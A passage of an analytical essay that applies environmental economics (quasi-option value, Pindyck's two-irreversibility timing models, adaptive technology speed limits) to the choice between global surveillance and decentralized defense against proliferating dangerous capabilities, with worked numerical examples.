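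Irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint. In a numerical example, Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. When γ is 0.5, moving from no information to a message that shifts even odds to 70–30 cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. When γ is 2, better information raises consumption without the constraint, but with it, consumption falls slightly at some levels of accuracy and rises at others.

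Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think the irreversibility effect is less fragile than the literature suggests. They argue that conditions such as P ≥ 2A are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation does not show that learning favors acting. The example with γ = 2 supports them, since the condition failed there and learning still sometimes favored restraint. But Gollier and colleagues were asking when *every* improvement in information favors restraint, and the condition still matters for that guarantee.

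Narain and colleagues also ran simulations of the savings problem that separate dislike of risk from the wish to spread consumption evenly over time. However risk-averse people were, the irreversibility effect failed only when they were unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches the same conclusion about substitution over time, and adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to a planner who has kept more flexibility.

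Proliferation resembles a stock pollutant in some respects. Spreading powerful technology brings benefits now, but the capabilities persist and add to the danger later if offense dominates. The Ulphs' result therefore suggests that the prospect of learning need not favor tight restrictions today. If a civilization could offset early proliferation by tightening controls later, learning might justify letting more capability spread in the meantime. The analogy is weaker when the capability is knowledge, because lower emissions later can make up for high emissions now, whereas publishing fewer weapon designs later cannot make up for one already published. The irreversibility constraint would then bind much more tightly than in most models of warming, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

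### Learning that depends on acting

Critics challenged the second assumption in 1984. According to Fisher and Hanemann, Freeman's article on quasi-option value considered a planner who can learn about the consequences of development only by developing some of the land, and showed that this changes Arrow and Fisher's conclusions. J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger if developing is the only way to learn, and thought this needed no algebra.

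They disagreed about how often this happens. Their example of learning by acting is oil off California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil in commercial quantities. The uncertainty there is about the benefits of development. In most of the decisions to which economists had applied quasi-option value, the uncertainty was about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, which people could study through separate research.

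They also asked how much development it takes to learn. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. On that assumption, the planner needs only a minimal trial and can leave nearly all the land wild until the results are in. But if a small trial teaches little, the planner may have to develop more of the land to learn anything useful. The practical advice therefore depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish.

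The base example shows how the sign can reverse. Suppose waiting teaches nothing, but a limited trial of surveillance reveals with certainty whether offense or defense dominates. The trial leaves equipment and legal powers that nobody can remove, which lowers the value of decentralized defense in a defense-dominant world from 100 to 100 − k. After the trial, the civilization adopts full surveillance, worth 60, if offense dominates, and stays decentralized, worth 100 − k, if defense dominates. The average is 80 − k/2, while waiting without learning is worth only 60. The trial is better as long as k is less than 40, so here the prospect of learning favors an irreversible step.

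A more general definition of option value covers this case. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, define it as the difference between what later information is worth if the planner acts and what it is worth if the planner does not. They used it for pollution control with learning that does not depend on the decision, but the definition also makes sense when learning does depend on it. In the 1974 problem, information is worth nothing after development, so the whole difference favors waiting. In the surveillance trial, information is worth 20 − k/2 after the trial and nothing after waiting, so the difference favors the trial.

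This is not an argument for adopting full surveillance in order to learn. If nobody can dismantle it, the civilization cannot use what it learns afterward to change the decision. Learning by acting is valuable only when the act is small or reversible enough to leave something to decide.

### Speed limits on technology

Recent work on regulating technology differs in much the same way over where information comes from. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model of gradual adoption as one in which society learns publicly about a technology at a pace that regulators and firms cannot affect. Joshua Gans then built on their model by assuming that society learns only if somebody adopts the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, slower adoption gives society more time to learn before it is exposed to the risk, but in Gans's it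 also slows the learning.

*Technology Speed Limits* combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody knows which at the start. Information grows with scale and with time. Some facts may require both, such as a side effect that appears only after years of widespread use. New information can also change the meaning of old evidence, so the model does not treat the two kinds of learning as independent.

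The firm wants to scale up more than society does, either because it keeps a disproportionate share of the gains or because it does not bear all the harm. It may also know more than the regulator, who does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. The regulator can tax, subsidize or cap the technology, and judges each policy by its worst-case outcome.

The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scaling that changes as information arrives. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it controlled it directly, given what it currently knows. It forbids the firm to go beyond that level and charges nothing for any level below it.

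The first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than the speed limit. The firm may know nothing that the regulator does not, in which case the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part is to show that the speed limit always does at least this well. If the firm expands all the way to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have private reasons to think that caution is worthwhile, and since the firm is more eager to expand than society is, a level of caution that suits the firm also suits society.

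According to the second theorem, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would always be willing to carry out later. Any other policy with the same guarantee must have the same cap and must not penalize the firm overall for reaching it. It could still use payments to encourage the firm to move toward the cap. But once the firm was partway there, the regulator would want to remove those payments, because without them the firm is more likely to stop when it privately learns bad news. The firm could foresee this, so the original policy would not be credible. Repeating the argument backward from the last period leaves only the plain cap.

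In security, the technology could be any capability that is useful now but dangerous if offense dominates, and the regulator would cap how fast it spreads. The model could also apply to surveillance itself, if the agency building it gains the power but bears little of the loss of liberty. In both cases, the model assumes a regulator who can enforce the cap on everyone who matters, but rival states may not accept that enforcement.

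The theorems do not show that the cap should be low. The regulator's preferred path will rise slowly if people learn a lot by waiting and little by scaling, but it may rise quickly if most of the information comes from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, partly because people learned so much about the benefits and dangers from continued scaling.

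Going slowly also has an advantage unrelated to learning. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become safe as people develop countermeasures such as vaccines, though this is harder at larger scales. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, with the cap adjusted to account for this possibility. For a civilization facing dangerous technology, the time to develop countermeasures could matter more than quasi-option value. Time spent installing air filters or repairing software makes a defense-dominant future more likely, even if nobody gets better at predicting whether it will happen.

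### What a civilization could learn about the balance

Research and testing come closest to the learning that Arrow and Fisher had in mind. Engineers can measure how well filters remove airborne viruses, and security teams can find out how fast software flaws run out as they search for them. Such research doesn't require a global surveillance system, but it works best for known kinds of attack. A civilization could study all of those thoroughly without discovering the one that matters, like the inhabitants of Nielsen's planet, who have never seen fire.

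Research on offense is also more likely to cause proliferation than research on wild plants is to cause land clearing. An experiment showing that a small group could make a certain pathogen might answer an important question about the offense-defense balance, but also show others how to make it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) treat research and development as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Some lessons may therefore be worth forgoing, or seeking only where the results can stay secret.

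Trials of defensive technology involve learning by doing, as exploratory wells do, but they are mostly harmless and leave no lasting damage. A city could install air filtration in its schools and compare infection rates with those elsewhere. If the results were disappointing, it would have wasted some money but kept its other options. The main weakness of such trials is that they test defenses against natural infections, which do not deliberately adapt as an attacker would.

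Limited monitoring would provide much more evidence about whether global surveillance is necessary and would work than about the risk of tyranny. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could show how often people try to obtain dangerous sequences and how many false alarms the system produces. But officials who behave well while courts and voters can stop them may behave differently once nobody can. The most important lesson about global surveillance might therefore come only at full scale, when it would be too late to act on it.

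Full surveillance would also hide evidence about decentralized defense. If the police stop every attack during preparation, nobody sees whether filters, vaccines or secure software would have been enough. Research could supply some of that evidence, but a civilization under successful surveillance might keep believing it needed the system because nothing ever tested the defenses.

The remaining source of information is what happens as capabilities spread. Real incidents reveal things that are hard to study in a laboratory, such as how many people want to cause mass harm and whether they are competent enough to cause it. A failed attack, or one with few victims, could be a valuable warning. But if the first sign that offense dominates is a catastrophe, the civilization learns this only by suffering the harm it hoped to avoid.

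Years without a catastrophe make people more confident that defense dominates. Suppose offense-dominant and defense-dominant worlds are equally likely at the start, and that catastrophe has a 5 percent chance each year in the first and no chance in the second. After five quiet years, the probability that offense dominates has fallen to about 44 percent. With the values in the base example, that is just low enough to make permanent decentralized defense look better than surveillance, at about 61 against 60. After ten quiet years, the probability is still 37 percent. The reasoning is correct given the assumptions, but the civilization has become more willing to accept the risk without learning anything about how an attack would go.

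Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the worst case for many ordinary regulations, such as a constant tax on research, is a developer who at first learns nothing and then, as long as no disaster occurs, grows just optimistic enough to continue even though society would prefer to stop. They consider such learning natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, including engineered pandemics, and show that the losses can be unlimited without a hard cap on development.

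The calculation also overstates how much can be learned from years without incidents, because it treats the annual risk as constant. Years in which few people had dangerous capabilities are weak evidence about a time when many do, and even a correct judgment about today's balance may not hold at technological maturity. A civilization that waits for incidents before deciding may therefore have to let capabilities spread widely before the evidence is informative.

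## Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

In the 1974 problem, only building on wild land is irreversible. A planner who leaves the land wild can still build on it later. Climate policy is harder because delay and early action are both partly irreversible. If a government delays cutting emissions, more carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere, and some of it stays there for centuries. Acting early makes power companies and manufacturers spend money they can't recover if warming turns out to do little harm.

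Spending that cannot be recovered, called a sunk cost, is a reason to delay a policy until more is known, while lasting damage is a reason to act sooner. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit." Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the option to wait, so sunk costs bias it toward adopting a policy and sunk benefits bias it against adopting one.

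The choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense is similar, since surveillance and the spread of dangerous capabilities may both be hard to reverse. The climate models show how to weigh one irreversibility against the other.

### Pindyck's two-period model

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a society that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant every year. It can stop all emissions now, or wait ten years and then decide. Stopping costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. The pollutant accumulates, and about 2 percent of the stock decays each year. Each ton in the stock currently does $20 of damage a year. In year ten, society learns whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The discount rate is 4 percent.

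If M is the stock, E the yearly emissions and δ the decay rate, the stock changes according to

dM/dt = E − δM.

One ton emitted today does $20 of damage in the first year. Decay and discounting together shrink the yearly damage by 6 percent a year, so the present value of the ton's total damage is 20/0.06, or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage, and emissions that continue forever do 100 million/0.04, or $2.5 billion. Stopping them costs $2 billion, so the usual test shows a net benefit of $0.5 billion and favors acting now.

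The usual test compares acting now with never acting. To compare acting now with waiting, Pindyck calculates two amounts. A dollar in year ten is worth about 67 cents today.

- **The opportunity cost of acting now** is the expected saving from delay. Society keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has only an even chance of spending it. The saving is 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.67), or $1.330 billion.
- **The opportunity benefit of acting now** is the damage that delay would cause. Ten more years of emissions do $0.824 billion of damage. If the damage per ton turns out to be low, society will then let emissions continue, which adds an expected $0.419 billion. The total is $1.243 billion.

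Waiting is better by $0.087 billion. The calculation assumes that society will adopt the policy in year ten only if damage is high. This is society's best plan, because adopting then pays only if each ton does more than $16 of damage a year.

The result can also be split into the terms used for the land example. If society waited but learned nothing, it would go by the average of $20 and adopt the policy in year ten. It would lose $0.165 billion by waiting, because the extra pollution costs more than society gains by postponing the expense. Learning lets it avoid spending $2 billion on a policy that prevents only $1.25 billion of damage. That is worth $0.251 billion today, which is the quasi-option value. Waiting is better because this value is larger than the loss from delay.

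A small change in the decay rate reverses the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year, the opportunity benefit rises to $1.492 billion while the opportunity cost stays the same, so acting now is better by $0.162 billion. The table shows this and several other cases in billions of dollars. The row without decay and the last column extend Pindyck's calculations.

| Yearly decay | Possible damage per ton | Opportunity cost of acting now | Opportunity benefit of acting now | Advantage of waiting | Quasi-option value |
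|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.243 | 0.087 | 0.251 |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.492 | −0.162 | 0.168 |
| None | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.865 | −0.535 | 0.042 |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | 0.506 | 0.670 |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.989 | 0.341 | 0.670 |

With damage of $10 or $30, the two choices are equal at a decay rate of about 1.6 percent, which means half of any emission is gone after 43 years.

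### The good news principle

The last two rows of the table keep average damage at $20 but make the possible outcomes more extreme. This strengthens the case for waiting, even though the worse outcome is now $40 per ton. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", meaning that the value of waiting comes from the outcome in which pollution turns out to be fairly harmless.

Bad news leads to the same policy whether a society waited or acted at the start. If damage turns out to be high, the society that waited stops emitting in year ten, and from then on neither society emits anything. If damage turns out to be low, the society that acted early has spent $2 billion it didn't need to spend, and its regret is greater the lower the damage is.

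The principle depends on keeping the average fixed. If the bad outcome rises to $50 while the good one stays at $10, the average becomes $30. If current damage is also $30, the opportunity benefit of acting now rises to $1.655 billion, well above the opportunity cost of $1.330 billion. People who worry that an offense-dominant world could be worse than expected usually have this kind of change in mind, since they don't assume that a defense-dominant world would be correspondingly better.

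It also depends on damage rising in proportion to the stock. Pindyck's later *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020) stresses that each further degree of warming probably does more harm than the last. In his illustration, 2°C of warming that is certain to happen costs 4 percent of GDP, while a one-in-four chance of 8°C costs about 10 percent on average, although the average warming is the same. Early action then works partly as insurance, and more so if society is risk-averse. The same would apply to proliferation if a hundred groups with dangerous capabilities were more than ten times as bad as ten.

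### Policies that people can partly reverse

Pindyck next supposes that society can cancel the policy in year ten and recover a fixed share of the $2 billion. Society can then act early and still use the information to decide whether to continue.

With the base numbers, canceling the policy after good news is worthwhile only if society recovers more than 62.5 percent of its cost. Below that, keeping the unnecessary policy is cheaper than letting pollution resume, so the right to cancel has no value. If society recovers 90 percent, the opportunity cost of acting now falls to $0.726 billion and the opportunity benefit is $0.824 billion, so acting now is better than waiting by $0.098 billion. The two choices break even when society recovers about 75 percent.

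So a policy can be partly reversible but not reversible enough to justify early adoption. At a recoverable share of 70 percent, society would cancel the policy after good news but would still have done better to wait.

Pindyck also lets society choose the size of the cut, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate permanently, waiting is better by $0.068 billion. If it costs $1,000, acting now is better by $0.076 billion. But he assumes that society can adopt a policy only once, which favors waiting because a modest cut today rules out a larger one in year ten. He defends this assumption by arguing that large political sunk costs make policies hard to introduce and hard to change afterward. Those costs would probably be large for surveillance too.

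### Which effect is stronger for the climate

Charles Kolstad was among the first to analyze the two irreversibilities together. In his 1992 model, as Pindyck describes it, the pollutant never decays. If policy has no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to emit less now, as Arrow and Fisher's reasoning suggests. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning could be a reason to emit either less or more now.

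*Reflections on Irreversibility* (Fisher, 2000) summarizes two further studies that Kolstad published in 1996. In the theoretical one, the balance between the two irreversibilities depends on how fast the pollutant decays, how fast pollution-control equipment wears out, and how much damage people expect. In the other, a simulation based on William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy, sunk capital had a significant effect on the best policy, but the permanence of emissions had none. This was because society could always make up for emitting too much early on by cutting more later. Doing so never required negative emissions, so the rule against them made no difference.

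Fisher and Narain (2002), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar ranking with a different model. In their model, society divides its resources between consumption and equipment for reducing emissions, and learns by the second period whether serious warming has occurred and how harmful it is. The chance of warming can depend on the stock of greenhouse gases. When they varied how easily society could turn the equipment back into consumption, the best initial investment ranged from nothing, if the equipment was completely sunk, to about $30 billion, if it was fully convertible. The best investment stayed between about $19 billion and $20 billion when they varied the decay rate of the gases from zero to complete decay between periods.

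The difference is large, but the finding is not stable. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) used an earlier model that gave the opposite ranking. That model left out learning and allowed for a catastrophe that wipes out all future welfare. When Fisher described an early version of the later study in 2000, he still thought that the accumulation of gases mattered more than Kolstad had found, and that sunk investment mattered less. He warned that the policy implications were "quite sensitive to the way we model that reality."

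Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, argue that the literature had been too favorable to pollution. In their model, society can pay once to reduce the stock of pollution to the level it wants. If cleanup is cheap, society can pollute more than a standard calculation implies, because it can clean up later. If cleanup is expensive, the permanence of pollution dominates and society should pollute less. The two effects cancel at a cleanup cost of around $10 per ton. Using a cost of $27.28, from the 2007 version of DICE, they conclude that ignoring both irreversibilities could lead to too much pollution.

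Pindyck said in 2020 that "we don't know" which irreversibility matters more for climate policy. In his example, policymakers decide whether to reduce emissions now and again in 40 years. Reducing emissions by 80 percent costs 6 percent of GDP each time, and there is a 50 percent chance that carbon dioxide will prove harmless. If half of today's emissions disappear before the second decision, acting now saves an average of 4.5 percent of GDP, less than it costs, so waiting is better. If none disappear, acting now saves 7.5 percent and is better than waiting. If none disappear but the reduction costs 8 percent of GDP, acting now and waiting are about equally good.

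### From pollution to proliferation

The following mapping from climate policy to security is a construction, not a published result.

| Climate model | Choice of a security order |
|---|---|
| Yearly emissions | Dangerous capabilities that reach new actors in a year |
| Stock of pollutant | Actors who could cause great harm, and the knowledge others would need to join them |
| Decay | Obsolescence as defenses improve, or recovery of materials and equipment |
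| Damage per ton | Expected harm from each capable actor, which is high if offense dominates and low if defense does |
| Policy to cut emissions | Global surveillance |
| Sunk cost of the policy | Money, institutions and liberty that people would not get back |
| Deciding in year ten | Waiting, then choosing once the balance is clearer |

On this mapping, waiting makes most sense when dangerous capabilities spread slowly, become obsolete quickly, and would do little harm if defense dominates. Early surveillance makes most sense when those capabilities last and people could dismantle the system later.

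Under this mapping, investment in defense could also justify a longer wait. Climate models usually treat the decay rate as fixed by nature, but people can make a weapon obsolete sooner. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses makes every stolen sample from that family less dangerous. In Pindyck's example, raising the decay rate from 1 to 2 percent was enough to make waiting the better choice.

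In one respect, waiting to build surveillance would do less harm than the climate model implies. A policy that ends emissions does nothing about the pollution already in the air, whereas surveillance could restrain people who already have dangerous capabilities as well as keep others from getting them. A civilization that built it late would still gain some protection from existing capabilities, unless their spread had made surveillance unworkable.

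### Where the comparison breaks down

**Spread can be sudden.** In Pindyck's model, society emits the same amount every year, so it knows how much ten years of delay will add to the stock of pollution. But capabilities may barely spread for a decade and then reach thousands of people in a day because someone publishes a design or steals software. The average rate of spread would then be a poor measure of the risk of delay.

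People who know how to make a weapon can teach others, so the stock of knowledge can grow on its own, unlike a stock of carbon dioxide. In the equations, this growth is a negative decay rate. If the stock in Pindyck's example grew by 1 percent a year on its own, the policy would be worth adopting in year ten whenever each ton did more than $8 of damage. Damage is $10 even after good news, so the policy would be worth adopting either way and quasi-option value would be zero. If the stock grew by at least 4 percent a year, the rate at which society discounts the future, the total damage from one extra ton would be infinite.

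That last result is a sign that the model no longer fits. Once most people who want the knowledge have it, copying slows and one more copy does little additional harm. In Pindyck's model, each ton is as harmful as any other, but the first public release of a weapon design may do far more harm than the thousandth. The case for early action is therefore strong before the release and could be weak soon afterward, unless surveillance can also stop people from using what they know.

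**A surveillance order can entrench itself.** A factory owner can scrap pollution filters that are no longer needed, but the staff of a surveillance agency may want to keep their powers, and they would have detailed information about anyone trying to take those powers away. Pindyck treats the recoverable share as fixed, whereas the chance of dismantling surveillance could fall each year the system operates.

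This chance, written φ here, differs from Pindyck's recoverable share. Suppose that in his base example, society has a probability φ of being able to cancel the policy in year ten and recover the full $2 billion, and otherwise cannot cancel it at all. Acting now then recaptures a fraction φ of the $0.251 billion quasi-option value. The recaptured value outweighs the $0.087 billion advantage of waiting if φ is above about 34 percent. This threshold is for pollution and can't be applied to surveillance, but the example shows that early adoption can be reasonable without any guarantee of reversal. The relevant φ is the chance of dismantling surveillance in a world where defense dominates, since that is when people would want to dismantle it. They might not know that they live in such a world, because surveillance hides the evidence.

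**Lost liberty is not a money cost.** Fisher distinguishes losses that have good substitutes from those that don't. Burning a deposit of coal is irreversible, but other fuels can produce the same electricity. People who value the Grand Canyon for its own sake may accept no substitute for it. Most sunk costs in climate models are replaceable, because society can make up for a wasted investment by producing more of something else. Many people would accept no substitute for privacy and political freedom. For them, both sides of the security choice involve the kind of loss that first led environmental economists to study irreversibility.

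Liberty also differs from money in when people lose it. A government pays for equipment at the start, but people under surveillance lose some freedom every year. If they could switch the system off after ten years, they would regain all of their freedom from then on, but not what they lost in those ten years. In Pindyck's terms, a constant yearly loss that society can end at will counts as fully recoverable. The loss of liberty is therefore sunk mainly to the extent that people cannot switch the system off. This means analysts cannot estimate the losses from surveillance separately from the chance of dismantling it.

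### Why the climate ranking does not carry over

The finding that sunk capital matters much more than a lasting stock comes from features of the climate that proliferation may not share, so it doesn't establish that a civilization should put off surveillance.

Fisher and Narain attribute the weak effect of the lasting stock of greenhouse gases to timing. Each period in their model is ten years long, and the concentration of these gases changes little in that time, whatever the decay rate, so the chance of serious warming changes little too. But the spread of a dangerous technology could change greatly in ten years, especially if the technology consists mostly of information.

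Kolstad's ranking fails to carry over for a different reason. Once a weapon design is public, a civilization would want the equivalent of negative emissions, a situation that never arose in his simulation.

Surveillance may also be harder to reverse than climate investments. Those investments are costly, but they do not normally give anyone the power to prevent their removal. If surveillance does, the case for delaying it could also be stronger than in any of these models. Both effects could be much greater in security than in climate policy, and the published rankings do not show which increase would be larger.

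The answer may vary by technology. Weapons that require rare materials and large facilities, such as nuclear weapons, spread slowly and visibly enough that the climate ranking might hold. The ranking is least likely to hold for a weapon that anyone could build from published instructions with ordinary equipment, which is also where Bostrom's argument for surveillance is strongest.

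## When waiting is itself a commitment to proliferation

Dangerous capabilities can spread while a civilization is still deciding how to deal with them. If they spread far enough, global surveillance may stop being possible. A civilization that meant to keep both options open would then have lost one without choosing to.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this tension for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. His "dilemma of control" is that people seldom know about a technology's harmful effects while they can still change the technology to avoid them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the automobile. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution. By the time the harm was obvious, so many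 other things depended on cars that change had become slow and expensive.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, applies Collingridge's dilemma to the question of when to act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. He advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He also thought nobody could predict a new technology's effects well enough to calculate expected gains.

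Croy objects that this last claim undermines the advice. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can say how much of it to buy without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. Every decision also closes some options and opens others, so the aim should be to keep the desirable ones. Croy thinks people can usually make at least rough predictions, and that a sensible choice depends on how good those predictions are.

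His criticism is a reason to put rough numbers on the choice of a security order, even though nobody knows the true ones. The dilemma also applies to both sides of that choice, because surveillance is itself a technology and is easiest to limit before anyone knows what its operators will do with it.

### The value of waiting

The base example assumed that a civilization that waits is sure to learn whether offense or defense dominates, that surveillance stays feasible, and that no catastrophe happens while it waits. The extension below drops all three assumptions. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

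Let m be the chance that the civilization learns the balance during the wait, q the chance that surveillance becomes infeasible, and h the chance of a catastrophe. For simplicity, these chances do not depend on each other or on which side dominates, and a catastrophe leaves the civilization with a value of 0. If no catastrophe strikes, the wait can end in three ways:

- **Surveillance is feasible and the balance is known.** The civilization picks the better order for the world it is in, which is worth 80 on average.
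- **Surveillance is feasible but the balance is still unknown.** The civilization has to go by the averages, so it adopts surveillance, for 60.
- **Surveillance is infeasible.** Only decentralized defense is left, which is worth 55 on average whether or not anyone knows the balance.

As long as surveillance is feasible, waiting is therefore worth 60 + 20m. Since that happens with probability 1 − q, the average over all three cases is (1 − q)(60 + 20m) + 55q. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and rearranging gives:

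Value of waiting = (1 − h)[60 + 20m − q(5 + 20m)]

If q is 1 and h is 0, this equals 55 for every value of m, which is what the civilization would have obtained by choosing decentralized defense at the start. In this case waiting is a commitment to proliferation, because even if the civilization learns that offense dominates, it can no longer do anything about it.

Even 55 could be too generous. Decentralized defense requires heavy investment in protective technology, and a civilization that is putting off a decision may not make that investment. Dangerous capabilities would then spread without the protection.

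The table gives the value of waiting when there is no risk of catastrophe. Surveillance now is worth 60.

| Chance of learning (m) | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.7 | q = 1 | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 55 | never better |
| 0.1 | 62 | 59.9 | 57.1 | 55 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 55 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80 | 72.5 | 62.5 | 55 | 0.80 |

The less likely a civilization is to learn the balance, the less risk of losing surveillance it can accept by waiting. If the chance of learning, m, is 50 percent, it can accept a risk, q, of up to 67 percent, but if m is 10 percent, it can accept only 29 percent. Information is useful here only if surveillance is still available, so the benefit of learning is 20m(1 − q). For this reason, waiting is not justified when q is above 0.8, even if learning is certain.

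### Catastrophe during the wait

With m at 0.5 and q at 0.3, waiting is worth 65.5, which is more than 60. Waiting becomes the worse choice if the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 8 percent. That figure covers the whole wait, so over a ten-year delay the risk would have to stay below about 0.9 percent a year.

The size of a possible catastrophe did not affect quasi-option value when waiting was safe, but it matters a great deal here. If a catastrophe is valued at −100 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 8 percent to about 3 percent, and at −1,000 it falls to about half a percent.

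The assumption that catastrophe is equally likely in both kinds of world makes waiting look worse than it may be. If a catastrophe can happen only where offense dominates, the overall threshold rises to about 14 percent, because the civilization has less to lose in those worlds and because getting through the wait without a catastrophe is some evidence that it is not in one of them.

Treating q as independent of the balance, by contrast, overstates the value of waiting. Surveillance has to be nearly perfect if a single missed attacker could kill millions, so it probably becomes infeasible sooner in a world where offense dominates. Suppose the chance of losing the surveillance option is 60 percent in that world and zero in the other. The average is still 30 percent, but waiting is now worth 60 instead of 65.5, because the civilization loses surveillance only in the world where it needs it.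 Waiting is then no better than adopting surveillance at once.

### How long to wait

All three chances increase with the length of the wait. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance of learning the balance if it is still unknown, a 5 percent chance that surveillance becomes infeasible if it is still feasible, and a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows the value of waiting for a fixed number of years and then deciding.

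| Years | m | q | h | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 62.6 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 57.1 |

Waiting is worthwhile for the first few years because there is a lot to learn and surveillance will probably still be possible afterward. With each later year, the civilization is less likely to learn the answer, and the answer is less likely to be useful. If it waits 15 years, it would have done just as well to adopt surveillance immediately.

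The civilization could do somewhat better than these figures by acting as soon as it learns the balance. But with any constant yearly chance of losing surveillance, the value of waiting falls to 55 or less if the wait is long enough. A reasonable delay can therefore become a bad one without any event marking the change. At year 10 in this example, the civilization might well feel that it needs only a little more evidence, since it has probably already learned the answer or come closer to it than ever. If it still doesn't know, though, the years it has already waited add nothing to the value the formula gives.

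### If surveillance can be dismantled

The calculations so far assume that surveillance is permanent. Suppose instead that people who learn that defense dominates can dismantle it with probability φ. Early surveillance then has a chance of 0.5 × m × φ of ending in a free and safe world worth 100 instead of 60, so its value is

60 + 20mφ.

This makes early adoption more attractive. With m at 0.5, q at 0.3 and no risk of catastrophe, adopting surveillance now is better than waiting if φ is above 0.55. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, that threshold falls to about 0.22. If people could always dismantle surveillance, any chance that waiting would rule it out would justify adopting it first.

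That conclusion holds only if people learn as much about the balance under surveillance as they would while waiting. They may learn less, since successful surveillance leaves ordinary defenses untested. If surveillance cuts the chance of learning from 0.5 to 0.1, early adoption is worth at most 62, compared with 65.5 for waiting without catastrophe risk. Whether φ could be high depends on how such systems become entrenched.

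### When delay leads to surveillance

Waiting can also end in centralized control that nobody chose. Bostrom describes a society that drifts toward total transparency without any great shock, because collecting information keeps getting easier. Consumer apps, targeted advertising and measures against child abuse or small terrorist attacks could each add to the capacity for surveillance, until very little more would be needed to make it total. In 2019 he thought states' ability to monitor their citizens was growing faster and more robustly than effective global governance, though encryption made the trend in monitoring less clear online.

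Let c be the chance that surveillance arises this way during the wait and nobody can remove it. If q and h are zero, waiting is worth 60 + 20m(1 − c). When c is 1, waiting is worth 60 whatever the civilization learns, so it amounts to choosing surveillance.

A patchwork of national and commercial monitoring would probably be worse than a system built on purpose, because nobody would have designed safeguards for the whole. It might threaten liberty everywhere and still miss a group making a pathogen. If surveillance by drift is worth only 40 and m is 0.5, waiting is worse than building a proper system now if c is above one-third.

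Drift also gives people who lean toward decentralized defense a reason to commit early. Suppose they think defense will dominate with probability 0.6, which makes permanent decentralized defense worth 64. If they have a 10 percent chance of learning the balance, and drift ends in surveillance worth 60, waiting is better than committing to decentralized defense only if c is below one-third. This assumes that a commitment would stop the drift, but a law that a later government can repeal might not.

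Waiting in a plural world is therefore not necessarily neutral. Proliferation and centralization could both advance in the meantime, in different technologies or countries, and each would reduce the value of whatever people learn.

### Bostrom's argument about lead times

Bostrom thinks it is risky to leave policing and global governance as they are until a specific vulnerability becomes visible, because institutions are slow, warning may be short, and improvised cooperation is unlikely to make up for lost time.

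Bostrom's main evidence that institutions are slow is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An international agreement takes time because somebody has to explain why it is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up a way to carry it out. A single holdout can delay the agreement for years, and by the time it agrees, another country may have changed its mind. Domestic surveillance needs fewer countries to agree, but Bostrom still expects a system like the High-tech Panopticon to take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support.

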